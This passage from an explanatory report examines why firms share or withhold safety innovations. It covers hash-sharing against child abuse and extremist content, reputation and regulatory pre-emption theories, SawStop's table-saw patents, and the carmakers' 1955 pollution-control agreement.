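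PhotoDNA can find only images that someone has already put on a list. To find new material, companies increasingly use classifiers, AI programs trained to recognise likely abuse. The number of Tech Coalition members using classifiers on images rose from 13 in 2022 to 41 in 2025.

### Who decides what goes on the lists?

American companies must report the abuse material they find to NCMEC. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list for companies. Sony's games business, for example, contributes to the shared lists by reporting material that NCMEC then turns into hashes. This greatly reduces free-riding, because companies contribute by filing reports that the law already requires.

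The IWF searches the internet and takes reports from the public, the police and companies. The IWF's *All-time hash data* explains that a person grades every image and a separate team checks the grading. The IWF also exchanges data with the British police's database of abuse images. In 2025 it added 317,101 new images and videos to its list.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs a database of hashes of terrorist and violent extremist content. Member companies themselves add hashes of material they have found, following common criteria, and each decides under its own rules what to do about a match.

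| Database | Latest size | Who uses it | Who checks the entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC's list for companies | Over 12.1 million hashes (end of 2025) | 78 companies | NCMEC's analysts |
| IWF Hash List | 3,224,085 hashes (end of 2025) | 54 members | The IWF's assessors and quality team |
| GIFCT database | 408,000 distinct items (2024) | GIFCT's members | Mainly the companies that add them |

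Adding these figures together would give a misleading total. The first two lists overlap because the IWF has made its PhotoDNA hashes available through NCMEC's platform since 2019 (IWF, *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*, 2019). GIFCT counts distinct items, each of which can have several hashes. In 2022, its 2.1 million hashes corresponded to about 370,000 items.

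Victims can also add images directly through NCMEC's Take It Down service. It creates hashes of nude or sexual pictures of them from before they turned 18 that they believe may be online, then sends the hashes to participating platforms. In 2025, people used it to seek the removal of more than 273,000 images and videos.

Sharing works less well when companies use different kinds of hash, because one kind cannot be converted into another. So NCMEC, Meta, Google and the non-profit Thorn, which makes detection tools, worked with the Tech Coalition to hash NCMEC's known abuse videos in several formats. They had hashed more than 784,000 videos this way by the end of 2025.

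### From sharing images to sharing suspects

Since 2023 the Tech Coalition's members have also exchanged information about offenders through a system called Lantern. A company that discovers an offender can share "signals", such as a username, an email address or a hash, and other companies can look for the same person on their own services. In 2025, 31 companies shared nearly a million signals. These contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content.

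In one case, police asked Meta for information about a man who was producing and distributing abuse material. Meta investigated and shared signals through Lantern. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used the signals to find 18 accounts linked to suspected sales or purchases of such material, which it could not have done with a hash list. Microsoft found several Xbox accounts connected to the case. Police later made multiple arrests.

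But a wrong signal can do more harm than a wrong hash match. A reviewer can usually spot a false match by looking at the picture, whereas a mistaken suspicion about a person could spread from one platform to another. Companies that receive a signal therefore need to investigate it themselves before they close an account.

### Why competitors agreed to share

Microsoft lost almost no competitive advantage by giving away PhotoDNA, because few people choose an email or photo service for its ability to detect child abuse images. Microsoft had already paid to develop the program. Almost everyone condemned such images, so helping a competitor remove them carried little risk to Microsoft's reputation.

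Offenders' use of several platforms gave Microsoft a more complicated motive for sharing PhotoDNA. An image that first appears on a rival's service can easily turn up on Microsoft's later, so Microsoft gains from a list that includes images found on every platform. The list grows faster when more platforms have a tool for finding the images. Giving away PhotoDNA therefore made the shared lists more valuable to Microsoft. However, if only Microsoft had been able to detect known images, some offenders would probably have moved to its competitors, and a purely selfish company might have welcomed that.

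Courtney Gregoire, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, said the company did not want illegal content on its own services and wanted as many organisations as possible to have PhotoDNA. Microsoft had both moral and commercial reasons to share it, so the case is little evidence of what the company would have done if sharing had been expensive.

Companies that use a free program still have to install it, review the matches and report what they find, which earns them no money. NCMEC's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms* suggests that this puts some companies off, and describes adoption as very uneven. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to NCMEC, but only just over 300 did so in 2025, and five of them filed more than 75% of the companies' reports. Some of the others may host few images, and the figure of 78 users for NCMEC's list excludes companies that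 rely only on another organisation's list. Still, these numbers are low for tools that have been free for so long.

### How much has it achieved?

Reports to NCMEC grew from 1 million in 2014 to 10 million in 2017, after PhotoDNA and similar tools became widely available, and reached 21.3 million in 2025. Cecelia Gregson, a prosecutor in Washington State, estimated in 2018 that 90% of her investigations began with reports from companies that used PhotoDNA. Google has estimated that about 90% of the imagery it reports is already known. These figures are good evidence that hash matching finds much material that companies would otherwise have missed.

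It is much harder to tell whether the amount of abuse imagery in circulation has fallen. The number of reports rises when companies search harder, even if offenders share no more than before. Companies also rarely disclose how many images each technology found. Recirculation remains a serious problem, since just over half of the 29.4 million images that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 were duplicates. One child's images have circulated for 20 years and appeared in submissions to NCMEC more than 1.4 million times.

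More reports do not always help the police. In 2025, more than 10% of companies' reports contained too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence had happened. Amazon's AI services filed over 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse images in AI training data, with no usable details of a victim or offender, although NCMEC says their reporting improved in early 2026. Investigators also waste time on false positives (The Washington Times, 2026).

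### Why extremist content is harder

An image of child sexual abuse is illegal almost regardless of who posts it or why. The IWF can grade images against an Interpol standard for material that is illegal in all 196 of Interpol's member countries. Terrorist content has no equivalent. The same video of an attack may be propaganda in one post and part of a news report or evidence of a war crime in another. Governments also disagree about which groups are terrorists. So even when a hash shows that two videos match, a platform still has to decide whether to remove the second one.

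GIFCT's database has therefore raised more questions about what belongs in it. VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database* lists a 2023 paper in which GIFCT considered broadening the categories the database covered. A later working group reviewed the criteria for inclusion, and GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* promised changes during 2025 to make the database more transparent and accurate. Member companies run GIFCT's operating board, with advice from an independent committee, so GIFCT is less independent of the platforms than NCMEC or the IWF.

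Even so, GIFCT gained a record seven new members in 2025, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and the AI developer Anthropic, according to *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). GIFCT also has a system for helping members share information during attacks that have an online element, which it activated 14 times in 2025, up from seven in 2024.

### Secret lists and wider uses

Critics of hash matching worry that someone could add other content to a list, by accident or on purpose, without users ever knowing. Outsiders cannot easily check, because they generally cannot legally possess the images behind the hashes. Publishing the hashes alone would not help much, since nobody could tell what most of them stood for. NCMEC's repeated reviews protect against honest mistakes, but users still have to trust NCMEC itself. Apple developed its own perceptual hash, NeuralHash, but abandoned its plans to use it after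 critics objected.

Since 2009, PhotoDNA's licence has also expanded to cover terrorist content and intimate images of adults. There are good reasons for both additions, but they show how easily a company can turn a tool built for one kind of content to another, and the next one might be more controversial. Microsoft can at least refuse to license a use it dislikes, which Meta cannot do with its open-source tools.

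### What the law requires

American law does not require platforms to search for child abuse material, but they must report it once they become aware of it, as *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) explains. A company that does not search can therefore avoid making many reports. In Britain, codes of practice under the Online Safety Act now require services to use hash matching, so detection there does not rely solely on voluntary action.

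Platforms in the European Union have needed an exemption to scan private messages since December 2020, when EU rules on confidential communications began to cover messaging services and webmail. A temporary exemption adopted in 2021 allowed voluntary scanning to continue. The European Parliament rejected an extension on 26 March 2026, and the exemption lapsed on 3 April. The EU restored it in July, and it now runs until April 2028. Europalov's *Europaparlaments- og rådsforordning (EU) 2026/1881* (2026) reproduces the new regulation's reasoning, which calls on companies to minimise false matches, publish their error rates and let users complain.

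The EPP Group, the main centre-right party in the European Parliament, supports scanning. Its *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* claimed that the lapse caused authorities to miss as many as 55,000 reports a day. That figure is almost certainly too high for Europe alone, because NCMEC received only about 58,000 reports a day worldwide in 2025.

The restored exemption does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages, which the platform cannot read. In the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), France accepted the regulation but expressed "serious concern" about leaving out encrypted messages. Italy, by contrast, told the Council that it strongly opposed letting private companies, mostly from outside Europe, carry out mass scanning.

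The EU has been negotiating a permanent law since 2022, when the European Commission proposed making detection compulsory. According to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*, Denmark dropped compulsory scanning in autumn 2025 and steered the member states towards a voluntary system. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the member states now want to make voluntary scanning permanent, while the Parliament wants compulsory searches aimed only at suspects. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan voluntarily.

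Ireland, which is chairing the member states' negotiations, has also proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages. German lawyers warn that this could allow companies to check images on users' devices before encrypting them. Nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The negotiators were due to finish on 8 December 2026 but still disagreed on important points six days before.

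## Does fear for a shared reputation, or of new law, explain the sharing?

The European Commission proposed compulsory scanning after platforms had shared detection tools voluntarily for more than a decade. In other industries too, firms have shared safety knowledge while legislators were threatening to act, or after one firm's accident had made people distrust all of them. Researchers have developed a theory around each motive. In the first, firms are protecting their collective reputation, the public's opinion of the industry as a whole. In the second, which economists call regulatory pre-emption, they act voluntarily to forestall or soften new law. (American lawyers also use "pre-emption" for federal law overriding state law, which is a separate matter.)

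The two motives overlap, because new law is one way a firm's accident can hurt its competitors, but they lead to different predictions. If firms fear for their collective reputation, an accident at one should lower the value of the others, especially those that outsiders see as similar, and firms should keep sharing even when no new law is likely. If they want to prevent a law, they should share more as their critics grow stronger, share where critics can see it, and lose interest once the threat has passed.

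### The reputation commons

Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett named the first theory in 2002, arguing that the firms in an industry share a "reputation commons". Like a common pasture, a shared reputation benefits everyone who uses it, and any one user can ruin it. Firms share a reputation only if outsiders judge one firm by what another does. Yue and Ingram explain why outsiders often do this in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*. Firms in an industry use similar technology, so one firm's accident may reveal a danger at the others. Outsiders also lack the knowledge to tell the firms apart, and they remember extreme cases best.

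Governments can have the same difficulty. Barnett and King give the example of America's toxic waste dumps. The government could not work out which companies had filled them, so it charged all chemical producers for the clean-up.

If outsiders could judge each firm accurately, firms would have little need for collective action. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) argues that activists would then target the dirty firms, customers would reward the clean ones, and each firm would have its own reason to improve. In practice, a firm that publishes its record gains little if its competitors publish nothing to compare it with. It may even attract more criticism, because activists can examine its record in detail.

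### What happened to competitors' share prices

Researchers have tested the theory with event studies, which measure whether a share price moved by more than the wider market can explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

β is how strongly the share usually follows the market, and α is the share's usual return when the market doesn't move. If α is zero and β is 0.8, a share that falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1% has an abnormal return of −2.2%.

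*Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* (Kalra, Henderson and Raines, 1995) found that Union Carbide's shares lost about 32% by this measure after the disaster. Chemical companies that used substances similar to the one that leaked lost up to 2.7%, and other chemical companies lost up to 1.7%. The larger loss among companies using similar substances fits the theory, but the difference is too small to mean much. Both groups recovered all their losses within 20 trading days, by which time Union Carbide was still down 26%.

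Investors therefore seem to have decided within a month that the disaster would cost competitors little. They may have been too optimistic, since the public's opinion of the industry kept falling. Barnett and King also quote a trade magazine's report that insurers had become reluctant to cover any business associated with chemicals, even if it posed no danger to the public.

Blacconiere and Patten (1994), in *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*, also found that competitors lost value after Bhopal. Those that had already disclosed more environmental information in their financial reports lost less. This fits Lenox's argument that a firm's reputation depends less on its industry when outsiders know more about the firm itself.

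Researchers disagree about whether the accident at Three Mile Island hurt other electricity companies. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) found that it did. According to the summary in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island* (Aktar, 2005), the 83 companies in the study lost an average of 4% in five weeks. Those with at least a fifth of their capacity in nuclear power lost 6.6%, and those whose reactors came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's lost 6.9%.

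*An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* (Chen, Linke and Zumwalt, 1983) concluded instead that the effect on other companies was negligible. But its main test was for a change in average weekly returns over the 60 weeks after the accident, and a single loss of 6.6% spread over 60 weeks is only 0.11% a week. The weekly returns of the paper's nuclear group had a standard deviation of 2.1%, so the margin of error on a 60-week average was more than twice as large as the effect. The same test found no significant loss even for the plant's owner, which had warned its shareholders that it might go bankrupt. The result is therefore weak evidence against that of Bowen and colleagues.

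Aktar's own study covered both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Nuclear companies lost more if they were already in trouble with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or had reactors near large populations. Investors evidently distinguished between companies to some extent, and they seem to have worried about regulators as well as public opinion.

One firm's disaster does not always hurt its competitors. Patten and Nance's *Regulatory cost effects in a good news environment* found that the shares of 25 other oil companies made abnormal gains after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, perhaps because the spill pushed up fuel prices. Companies that discussed Alaskan operations in their reports gained less, probably because they were more exposed to new rules. But *The BP Oil Spill* reports that other companies operating in American waters lost value after BP's 2010 spill in the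 Gulf of Mexico.

### Did Responsible Care protect the industry's reputation?

Barnett and King tested whether the chemical industry's programme reduced this spillover harm. They identified 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that killed or injured somebody, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. They measured the abnormal returns of other companies over the five days after each accident, using a sample of 735 companies with chemical operations.

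| Period | Average loss at other firms in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–1984) | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–1989) | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | Negligible |

The middle figure is surprisingly large. Over the whole period, the company that had the accident lost an average of only 1.0% itself.

Barnett and King found no sign that the time since Bhopal explained the fall after 1989, which counts against one other possible cause, fading memories of the disaster. They also found that the improvement was in the effects of accidents at member companies, even after allowing for differences between years. Members were no better protected than other firms when another firm had an accident. Barnett and King conclude that members "wall in" the effects of their own accidents, which benefits the whole industry, including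 firms that never joined.

This makes it harder to explain why firms did not free-ride. Lenox's later paper, *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, used ten years of data on the chemical industry and found that firms seemed to take part to keep a generally useful programme alive rather than to gain benefits reserved for members.

But firms can protect a shared reputation without sharing safety knowledge. Barnett and King measured the damage per accident, whereas better safety would mainly have reduced the number of accidents. They think members limited the damage through outreach. Companies held thousands of plant tours, and their association spent millions on advertising. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said he had lost many of his fears, although he did not expect the industry to be safe all the time. Barnett and King did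 not measure how much outreach each firm did, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. It would explain how the programme could help the industry's reputation without making members any cleaner.

### How voluntary action can stop a law

The best-known model of regulatory pre-emption comes from *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a 2000 paper by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett. In the model, an industry first chooses how much to do voluntarily. Its critics then decide whether it is still worth paying to organise, which they must do before they can lobby for a law. If they go ahead, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard.

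Suppose safety runs from level 0 to level 10, and each level is worth $10 million to the critics. Reaching level z costs the industry $0.5 million × z². Everyone expects a campaign to produce a law requiring level 8. The campaign would cost the critics $30 million, and fighting it would cost the industry $8 million. If the industry voluntarily adopts level v, the critics gain from campaigning only if

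10 × (8 − v) > 30

This is true whenever v is below 5. At level 5 the critics no longer gain from a campaign, so the industry stops there. It spends $12.5 million, instead of $32 million complying with the law and $8 million lobbying.

If the critics could organise for $10 million, the industry would have to reach level 7 to stop them. If organising cost more than $80 million, the industry would do nothing, because no campaign would be worth the expense. A stronger threat therefore produces more voluntary action, even if no law passes.

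A firm may also share what it knows to bring its industry up to the threshold at which critics leave it alone. For example, critics might judge an industry of two equally sized firms by their average safety level. If one firm is at level 7 and the other at level 1, the average is 4. If the safer firm shares a technique that raises the other to level 3, the average reaches 5 and the critics take no action.

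Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on American factories' emissions of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of how easily critics in each state could organise. Emissions fell faster where more people belonged to such groups, as the model predicts, but people in those states may also have put pressure on factories in other ways, for instance as customers, employees or neighbours. The test also doesn't show how firms cut their emissions, which they could have done without telling their competitors anything.

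### Can a weaker voluntary standard be better than a law?

In the example, the industry stops at level 5 although the law would have required level 8. Maxwell and colleagues argue that this can still leave everyone better off. The critics get $50 million of benefits without a campaign. A campaign would bring them $80 million of benefits but cost them $30 million, leaving them with the same $50 million. The industry saves $27.5 million. More generally, critics who could campaign and choose not to must expect to be at least as well off without the law, and neither side wastes money on lobbying. Maxwell and colleagues show that this holds under certain conditions.

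One objection is that the people who campaign are rarely the only ones who benefit. Suppose other people, who never contribute to campaigns, also gain $10 million from each level of safety. They would get $80 million from the law but only $50 million from the voluntary standard. This $30 million difference is larger than the industry's saving, so society would be better off with the law. The critics would still not campaign for it, because they consider only their own benefits and costs.

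The argument also assumes that critics know how much the industry is doing. If good publicity makes level 2 look like level 5, the critics take no action and get only $20 million of benefits. In Gunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994), a study of Responsible Care in Australia and the United States, critics complain that self-regulation usually has weak standards, ineffective enforcement and secret, mild punishments. Yue and Ingram report similar worries that such programmes are a smokescreen.

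Firms can also relax once a campaign ends, whereas a law stays in force until repealed. The Scholars Strategy Network (2013) warns that activists who put all their energy into voluntary campaigns may weaken society's long-term capacity to limit corporate abuses. It suggests that private efforts may work best as a supplement to government enforcement.

The case for pre-emption is therefore strongest when critics can check what firms do and represent most of the people at risk. It is much weaker for technical dangers that outsiders can't see, where safety knowledge is also most likely to stay inside companies.

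### When firms share knowledge instead of buying publicity

In the decision rule, a firm gains from sharing because sharing makes an accident at a competitor less likely. The firm could also lower s, its share of the damage, by persuading people that the accident was unusual or that its own plants are different, or it could lobby against any law that might follow. A firm that cares only about its profits will choose whichever of these is cheapest.

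Firms can sometimes distance themselves from accidents very easily. Gunningham predicted that after the Exxon Valdez spill, few oil companies would put their names on tankers, and they might leave ownership to subsidiaries or contractors. He thought this would be much harder for chemical companies, because people can easily trace an explosion to a plant and its owner. One chemical executive said the major companies had concluded that they could not "advertise their way out of it". This difficulty may help explain why Responsible Care seems to have done more to reduce accidents than pollution. Explosions make the news, while routine emissions mostly appear in a public register that few people read.

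Firms also have more reason to share if the worst performer determines the reputation of them all. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine producers, argues that this is increasingly common. If three firms are at safety levels 9, 8 and 4 and the public judges them all by the 4, the best firm gains nothing by moving to 10 but a good deal by helping the worst firm reach 5. Nuclear operators did much the same when they sent staff to help weak plants.

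Even then, competitors may not trust each other enough to cooperate. Yue and Ingram report that after a sweatshop scandal at El Monte, California, in 1995, some clothing companies tried to form an alliance against sweatshops, but their rivals suspected a competitive trick and the efforts failed. New York's banks cooperated more successfully. In a panic, one bank's failure could make depositors distrust the rest, so the banks' clearing house inspected its members and could punish or expel them. Yue and Ingram credit the clearing house with making members more prudent and limiting the damage to confidence.

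A threat of new law can also make a voluntary programme stricter. In his article for the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King wrote that effective programmes discipline their members through either this threat or pressure from campaign groups. An industry that completely removed the threat might therefore lose one of its main ways to make members improve.

### Which of the five cases do these motives explain?

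| Case | Fear for collective reputation | Hope of forestalling law |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | Strong, because an accident anywhere threatens every plant | Weaker, because regulators tightened the rules anyway and operators kept sharing |
| Airlines | Moderate, and mainly for large disasters | Weak, because the regulator helps to run the data pool |
| Responsible Care | Strong after Bhopal | Strong at first, but the programme continued after the law had come to cover most of its activities |
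| PhotoDNA and hash lists | Some, but Microsoft had other good reasons to share | Little sign of it when Microsoft donated the program in 2009 |
| Volvo | Weak | Very weak, because Volvo's evidence supported new law |

INPO keeps nuclear operators' reports and scores confidential, whereas a firm that only wanted to look safe would probably publicise what it shared. The operators therefore seem to have wanted to prevent accidents, not merely to reassure the public. Responsible Care was also partly about safety, but its first code dealt with community outreach, which suggests that its members cared more about how they looked.

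The wish to pre-empt new law may better explain why platforms still share detection tools than why they began. The EU governments' retreat from compulsory scanning fits the pre-emption model, since a compulsory law is less valuable when platforms already act voluntarily. But a decade of sharing had not stopped the Commission from proposing compulsory scanning.

Neither motive explains well why Volvo shared its three-point belt. Carmakers share a reputation to some extent. Barnett and King cite a study in which General Motors' shares fell by more than those of Ford or Chrysler when one of those two recalled its cars. But a recall reveals a manufacturer's mistake, which may make buyers wonder about other manufacturers. A death in a competitor's car that had no three-point belt, if anything, made Volvo's cars look better. And by 1959, no scandal comparable to Bhopal had pushed carmakers to act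 together.

Volvo was also not trying to prevent new laws, since its accident study supported the case for belt laws. It could have profited from such laws, because it already fitted the belt and its competitors would have to pay to catch up, but if that had been its plan, it would have charged them for the patent.

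## When have firms withheld safety innovations, or shared them in order to delay?

The well-known cases of free sharing are a biased sample, because people celebrate a company that gives away a safety device and seldom hear about one that keeps it. The table saw maker SawStop kept its patents and campaigned for a rule that would have made devices like its own compulsory, which is roughly what Volvo could have done with the seat belt. Free sharing can also do harm. American carmakers shared their pollution controls with one another without charge from 1955, and the government later accused them of using the arrangement to hold those controls back.

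### The saw that stops when it touches skin

A table saw's circular blade sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes the wood into it, often by hand. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* gives the National Consumers League's figures of 54,850 blade injuries a year in the United States, including 4,000 amputations, at a cost to society of more than $4 billion.

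In 1999 Steve Gass, a patent attorney and hobby woodworker with a physics PhD, wondered whether he could stop a blade fast enough to prevent such injuries. His device puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Skin conducts electricity better than dry wood, so a finger changes the signal and triggers a brake, usually leaving the user with only a minor cut. Staff at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator, estimated that the technology could prevent or lessen 70 to 90% of blade injuries. According to *Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler*, they put the net benefit of making it compulsory at between $625 million and $2.3 billion a year.

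Gass first tried to license the brake to the established manufacturers. Ryobi came closest to agreeing, in 2002. By Gass's account, it would have paid no advance, only a royalty of 3% of the wholesale price of each saw with the brake, rising to 8% if most of the industry also took licences. Ryobi never signed, and Gass and his partners started making saws themselves. The manufacturers say 8% was too much for an unproven device that would also have forced them to redesign their saws and raise the price of the cheapest ones.

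The manufacturers may also have refused because selling one model with the brake would have given injured customers an argument that their other models were defective. SawStop later sued several manufacturers, accusing them of agreeing among themselves not to take licences. It lost because it had sued too late, so the courts never decided whether the accusation was true.

Once SawStop was selling saws, it had far less reason to share its brake than Volvo had to share its seat belt. Both companies suffered little when a competitor's customer was injured, so s was close to zero for both. But Volvo sold whole cars, and most buyers ignored the belt, whereas the brake was the main reason to buy a SawStop. Sharing it would have meant giving up a competitive margin (m) that made up most of SawStop's business.

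SawStop therefore defended its patents in court. In 2015 Bosch announced the Reaxx, a rival saw that dropped the blade below the table when it touched skin. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which ruled in 2017 that the Reaxx infringed its patents and barred Bosch from importing it. Pro Tool Reviews' *SawStop to Release 840 Patent to the Public* says that SawStop's lawsuits quashed almost every attempt by competitors to develop even remotely similar safety measures. SawStop could fairly reply that the same competitors had turned down a licence, and that without patents Gass would have had little reason to build a company around the brake.

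### Twenty-two years without a rule

In 2003, Gass and his associates asked the CPSC for a compulsory table saw standard. The commission began work on one in 2011 and published a proposal in 2017. Under the proposal, a saw could cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe moving towards the spinning blade at one metre per second. The saw would have to react within about 3.5 thousandths of a second, the time the probe takes to travel that far.

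Manufacturers could in principle have met this standard with any technology, but opponents said SawStop's patents left them no real choice. *CPSC Seeks Comments on Its Proposed Rule on Safety Standards*, published by the SBA Office of Advocacy, a federal office that speaks for small businesses, warned that every manufacturer would have to use SawStop's patented technology. It also cited the CPSC's estimate that redesigning and retooling would cost between $100,000 and $700,000.

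The CPSC tried again with its *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). In February 2024, SawStop (2024) promised to give up US patent 9,724,840 on the day the rule took effect, because opponents had identified that patent as their key obstacle. SawStop would have lost one patent, but only once the rule required its competitors to add an expensive feature that SawStop already sold.

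Two of the commissioners, Feldman and Dziak (2024), objected in *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop’s Intention to Act as a “Gatekeeper”* that SawStop owned more than 100 patents and was offering only one. It had also just sued Felder, a manufacturer whose technology CPSC staff had identified as a possible alternative. The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade association, similarly argued in *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule* that some of the remaining patents might cover almost any saw that reacted quickly enough. One of them, due to expire in 2026, covered using the blade's spin to pull it out of the way.

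In August 2025 the CPSC announced that it was dropping the rule. Peter Feldman, by then its acting chairman, said the agency would not "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". SawStop belongs to a German group, TTS Tooltechnic Systems. The formal withdrawal took effect on 29 September 2025, and any further attempt would need a new proposal, according to the Federal Register (2025) notice. SawStop's condition was never met, so it did not have to give up the patent.

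The CPSC had estimated that the rule would prevent or lessen more than 49,000 injuries a year, according to ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule*. That is about 89% of the National Consumers League's total and near the top of the staff's range. The rule could achieve that reduction only once new saws had replaced the old ones. Manufacturers had adopted the alternative, a voluntary standard for better blade guards, but injuries did not fall between 2010 and 2018.

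A free licence to all the patents would have removed the best argument of the rule's opponents, as Volvo's policy did for compulsory seat belts. The rule might still have failed, because manufacturers would still have had to pay to redesign their saws.

### The carmakers' free exchange of pollution controls

By the early 1950s, scientists had shown that cars were a source of the smog in Los Angeles, and Californian officials pressed the industry to act. On 1 July 1955 the carmakers signed an agreement to license their patents on pollution-control devices to one another without royalties and to exchange all their technical data on the devices. But each also agreed not to publish its development work, or offer a device to the public, unless all the others consented.

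In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to avoid competing on pollution controls. State of Washington et al.'s *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), a suit by fifteen states, closely follows the government's charges.

One charge concerned a simple device that feeds unburned fuel from the crankcase, the housing around the engine's crankshaft, back into the engine. General Motors had developed it, and it added only $5 to $10 to the price of a car, according to TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*. The carmakers had fitted it to cars sold in California from the 1961 model year. Allegedly, they could have fitted it nationwide for 1962, and at least some were willing to, but they agreed to wait until 1963. The states also alleged that the carmakers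 then agreed to delay an improved version that California planned to require.

The government also accused executives of lying when they said it would be "technologically impossible" to control exhaust fumes on all 1966 models. It said the carmakers managed this only because outside companies had developed similar devices. *TIME* names two outside companies that had developed exhaust controls, W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry. The carmakers rejected their systems and used their own.

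The carmakers also allegedly appraised outside inventors' patents together, and agreed that if one of them bought a licence, the others must be able to get equally good terms.

### How free sharing can weaken the reason to invent

Suppose a pollution control costs $10 million to develop, and the law will require it once somebody has shown that it works. If one of four carmakers patents the device and charges each of the other three $6 million, it makes a profit of $8 million. Each carmaker would rather own the patent than pay to use it, so each has a reason to develop the device first.

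Now suppose the four have promised to share every such invention for free. The inventor loses its $10 million, and the other three get the device for nothing. Each does best by waiting for somebody else to invent it. They could split the cost and pay $2.5 million each. That would avoid duplicated work, and it is the best argument for joint research. But if they would rather not have the law, none of them has a reason to hurry.

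An outside inventor could still break the deadlock by selling licences to all four firms for $24 million. But if the four bargain together and offer only $2 million each, the inventor would collect $8 million for a $10 million project and so would not start it.

The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission warn in their patent-licensing guidelines that firms may do less research if they must license current and future technology to one another at minimal cost, because each can free-ride on the others. The agencies are mainly concerned about arrangements that include a large share of the firms able to do the research. The carmakers' agreement was one of these, since it covered nearly the whole American industry.

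A veto over new devices makes matters worse, because the most reluctant firm can hold back all the others. Even if a firm has already paid for an invention, it cannot win customers or goodwill by introducing it first, and regulators do not get to see that the device works.

### What the carmakers replied

The carmakers denied any wrongdoing. General Motors et al.'s *Brief in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970) argued that they had begun to cooperate because California asked them to, before any law required pollution controls. They said competition would not have produced the devices, because a pollution control made a car more expensive and affected its performance without making it easier to sell. They also said that they needed a common way to measure emissions, and that they had put the crankcase device on Californian cars two model years before the state required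 it.

The argument about demand holds up well for 1955. If buyers won't pay for a device and no law requires it, a patent on it is worth very little, so sharing it for free removes little incentive to invent. The argument is much weaker after 1959, when California passed a law that led to compulsory exhaust controls. Inventors could then expect the law to create a market, and outside companies evidently did, since they spent their own money on exhaust controls.

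No court decided whether the carmakers had conspired to delay. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970) notes that a grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anybody. The civil case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, in which the carmakers admitted nothing. They said they settled to free their engineers from the litigation and because any further cooperation might have exposed those engineers to prosecution.

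States and cities then sued to make the carmakers fit pollution controls to older cars at their own expense. Judge Real (1973) dismissed these claims in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, ruling that antitrust law protects competition and cannot be used to clean up smog. He assumed for the sake of argument that the carmakers had agreed to delay installing devices, but the plaintiffs had conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay in developing them. He called the results of the joint effort "less than spectacular" and held that the exchange of patents was not illegal in itself.

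### What the settlement banned

The consent decree, reproduced in State of Washington et al.'s *Plaintiffs’ Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), made the carmakers leave the 1955 agreement. They could still exchange basic research and testing methods, and license specific existing patents. They also had to offer royalty-free licenses to anyone who asked for the patents covered by the agreement, which they had previously shared freely only among themselves.

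The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California relaxed the decree in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which was to last five years.

| Agreement between carmakers | 1969 decree | 1982 revision |
|---|---|---|
| To delay installing a device | Banned | Banned |
| To exchange confidential technical information | Banned, initially for ten years | Allowed, including in lawful joint research |
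| To cross-license future patents | Banned | Allowed if lawful, but the carmaker had to file a copy with the government |
| To restrict publicity about research | Banned | Same as for future patents |
| To appraise outsiders' patents jointly | Banned | Same as for future patents |
| To make joint statements to regulators | Mostly banned, initially for ten years | Allowed, but firms could not agree to withhold their own statements |

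By 1982 the government had accepted that carmakers could do research together, but it still would not let them agree on when to use the results.

### Research meant to create doubt

Tobacco companies used joint research for a worse purpose. In 1954, as evidence grew that smoking caused cancer, they promised in a newspaper advertisement to help fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". In the text, reproduced by PBS, they announced a joint Tobacco Industry Research Committee, to be led by a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" and advised by a board of scientists with no interest in the cigarette business.

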